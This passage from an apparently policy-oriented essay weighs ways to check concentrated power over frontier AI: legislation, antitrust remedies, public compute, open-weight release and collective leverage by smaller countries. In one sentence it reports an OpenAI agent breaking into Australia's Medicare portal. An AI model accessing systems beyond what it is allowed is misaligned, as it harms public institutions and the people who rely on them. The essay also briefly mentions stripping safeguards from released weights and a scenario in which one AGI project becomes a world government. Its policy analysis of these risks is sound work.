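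The safeguards also depend on people outside the executive branch. A legislature can require several providers, and courts can hear complaints from employees, but a determined leader might ignore both. The Sanders bill, for example, includes for-cause protection, but Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have weakened Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The strongest public option is therefore probably a body that can stop a dangerous model but doesn't control the models itself. An inspectorate or licensing agency fits that description better than a government-run project.

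### Competition remedies

Competition authorities can break up a company, block a merger or forbid a dominant firm from favouring its own products. The Sanders bill would require such a breakup for companies that run both AI and other businesses. Google DeepMind would then lose its direct claim on profits from Google's search advertising and have to raise money and rent chips like its rivals.

American courts have been cautious so far. In the Google search monopoly case, the Justice Department first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, then dropped the demand in 2025. The judge barred some exclusive distribution deals, including ones for Google's Gemini app, but didn't break up the company.

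Breaking up developers reduces each one's power but adds competitors, which makes the race more dangerous in most models of AI competition. Remedies aimed at chips and cloud services look safer. For instance, requiring cloud companies to offer chips on equal terms would reduce their power over developers without breaking up any developer. It would still make it easier for new developers to enter the market, so it would work best alongside safety rules that cover them too.

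### Public compute

Governments can also pay for computing power and decide who uses it. Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would buy roughly one gigawatt of capacity, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The gigafactories could support European developers and a lot of safety research, but they wouldn't put Europe level with the leading American companies.

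Owning the buildings also doesn't determine who controls the AI. Sanders and Schneier distinguish "public AI", which public institutions build and run, from "sovereign AI", which often means a government buying domestic infrastructure from big technology companies. Their example of public AI is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer. They concede Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models, but hope public models like it will set a standard for openness that companies have to match.

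Public models such as Apertus could plausibly lead companies to improve on privacy and copyright, where customers can compare products. But Apertus is too far behind the frontier to have much influence on how Anthropic handles a model that can write cyberweapons. Building public models may do more for safety by training people who understand frontier AI but don't work for its developers, because regulators and evaluators are short of such people.

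### Open-weight models

Releasing a model's weights spreads control further than any other measure. Mistral told Axios that open models under independent scrutiny are "the check on that concentration of power". Researchers can study an open-weight model for as long as they like without a company's permission, and a business that runs its own copy doesn't lose it when the developer changes its terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

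But nobody can recall released weights, so if researchers find a dangerous ability a month later, criminals can keep the old version and strip out its safeguards. Scrutiny helps most when a flaw can still be fixed, so ideally outsiders would study the weights under controlled access before release. That would provide much of the scrutiny Mistral argues for, but not the independence from the developer.

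Open weights are also a limited check on the most powerful companies, which have stronger models and far more chips to run them on. A hospital with an open model can stop buying from Anthropic, but it couldn't defend itself against a company with far stronger AI. The best policy probably depends on what a model can do. Open release makes sense for models that pose little risk of catastrophe, which include most of those in use. Delaying the release of a model with strong hacking skills would give defenders time to fix the flaws it can find. Even a long delay might not be enough for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

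### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, nationalise or break up. They rely on foreign companies for models and often for cloud services, and on foreign governments to allow their sale. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, customers everywhere lost access to two of its models for almost three weeks.

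They also rely on companies to tell them about accidents. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September, and then did so through a public mailbox. He points out that the rest of the world was absent when American companies and President Trump agreed on safety controls that month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which would help define how companies report incidents.

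Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improves fast enough. The paper also describes scenarios in which competitors soon catch up. But if one project did become a world government, a country with no say over any of the leading projects would have no vote in it.

Governments can use their purchasing power to ask for better terms. A contract could require notice of incidents within 72 hours, independent tests, and several months' warning before a company withdraws a service. One country's contract would give it little leverage over a large developer, since $500 million a year would be less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Twenty countries buying together could ask for more, as European Union members did when they bought COVID-19 vaccines jointly.

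Rules on market access give more leverage because they apply to private customers too. The European Union has few frontier developers of its own, but companies that want to sell to its 450 million people have to follow the AI Act. Smaller countries could require the same safety documents that companies already prepare for the EU, which would create little extra work. If a small country demanded something stricter, companies might stop selling there.

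Some countries without a leading developer control something the developers need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of AI memory. Together they could in principle make exports conditional on safety inspections. But they would struggle to do this against the US government's wishes, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch government tightened its export controls on chipmaking machines under American pressure.

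Joint projects can help poorer countries build expertise. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI safety institute with access to enough advanced compute to test frontier models itself. Kenya was then the only African member of the international network of such institutes. An African institute could test models in languages and conditions that American and European testers rarely consider, for example by checking whether a model refuses a dangerous request in Swahili or Hausa as reliably as in English. It would still need developers' permission to test models before release, so African governments would have more influence if they bought only from developers that allowed this testing.
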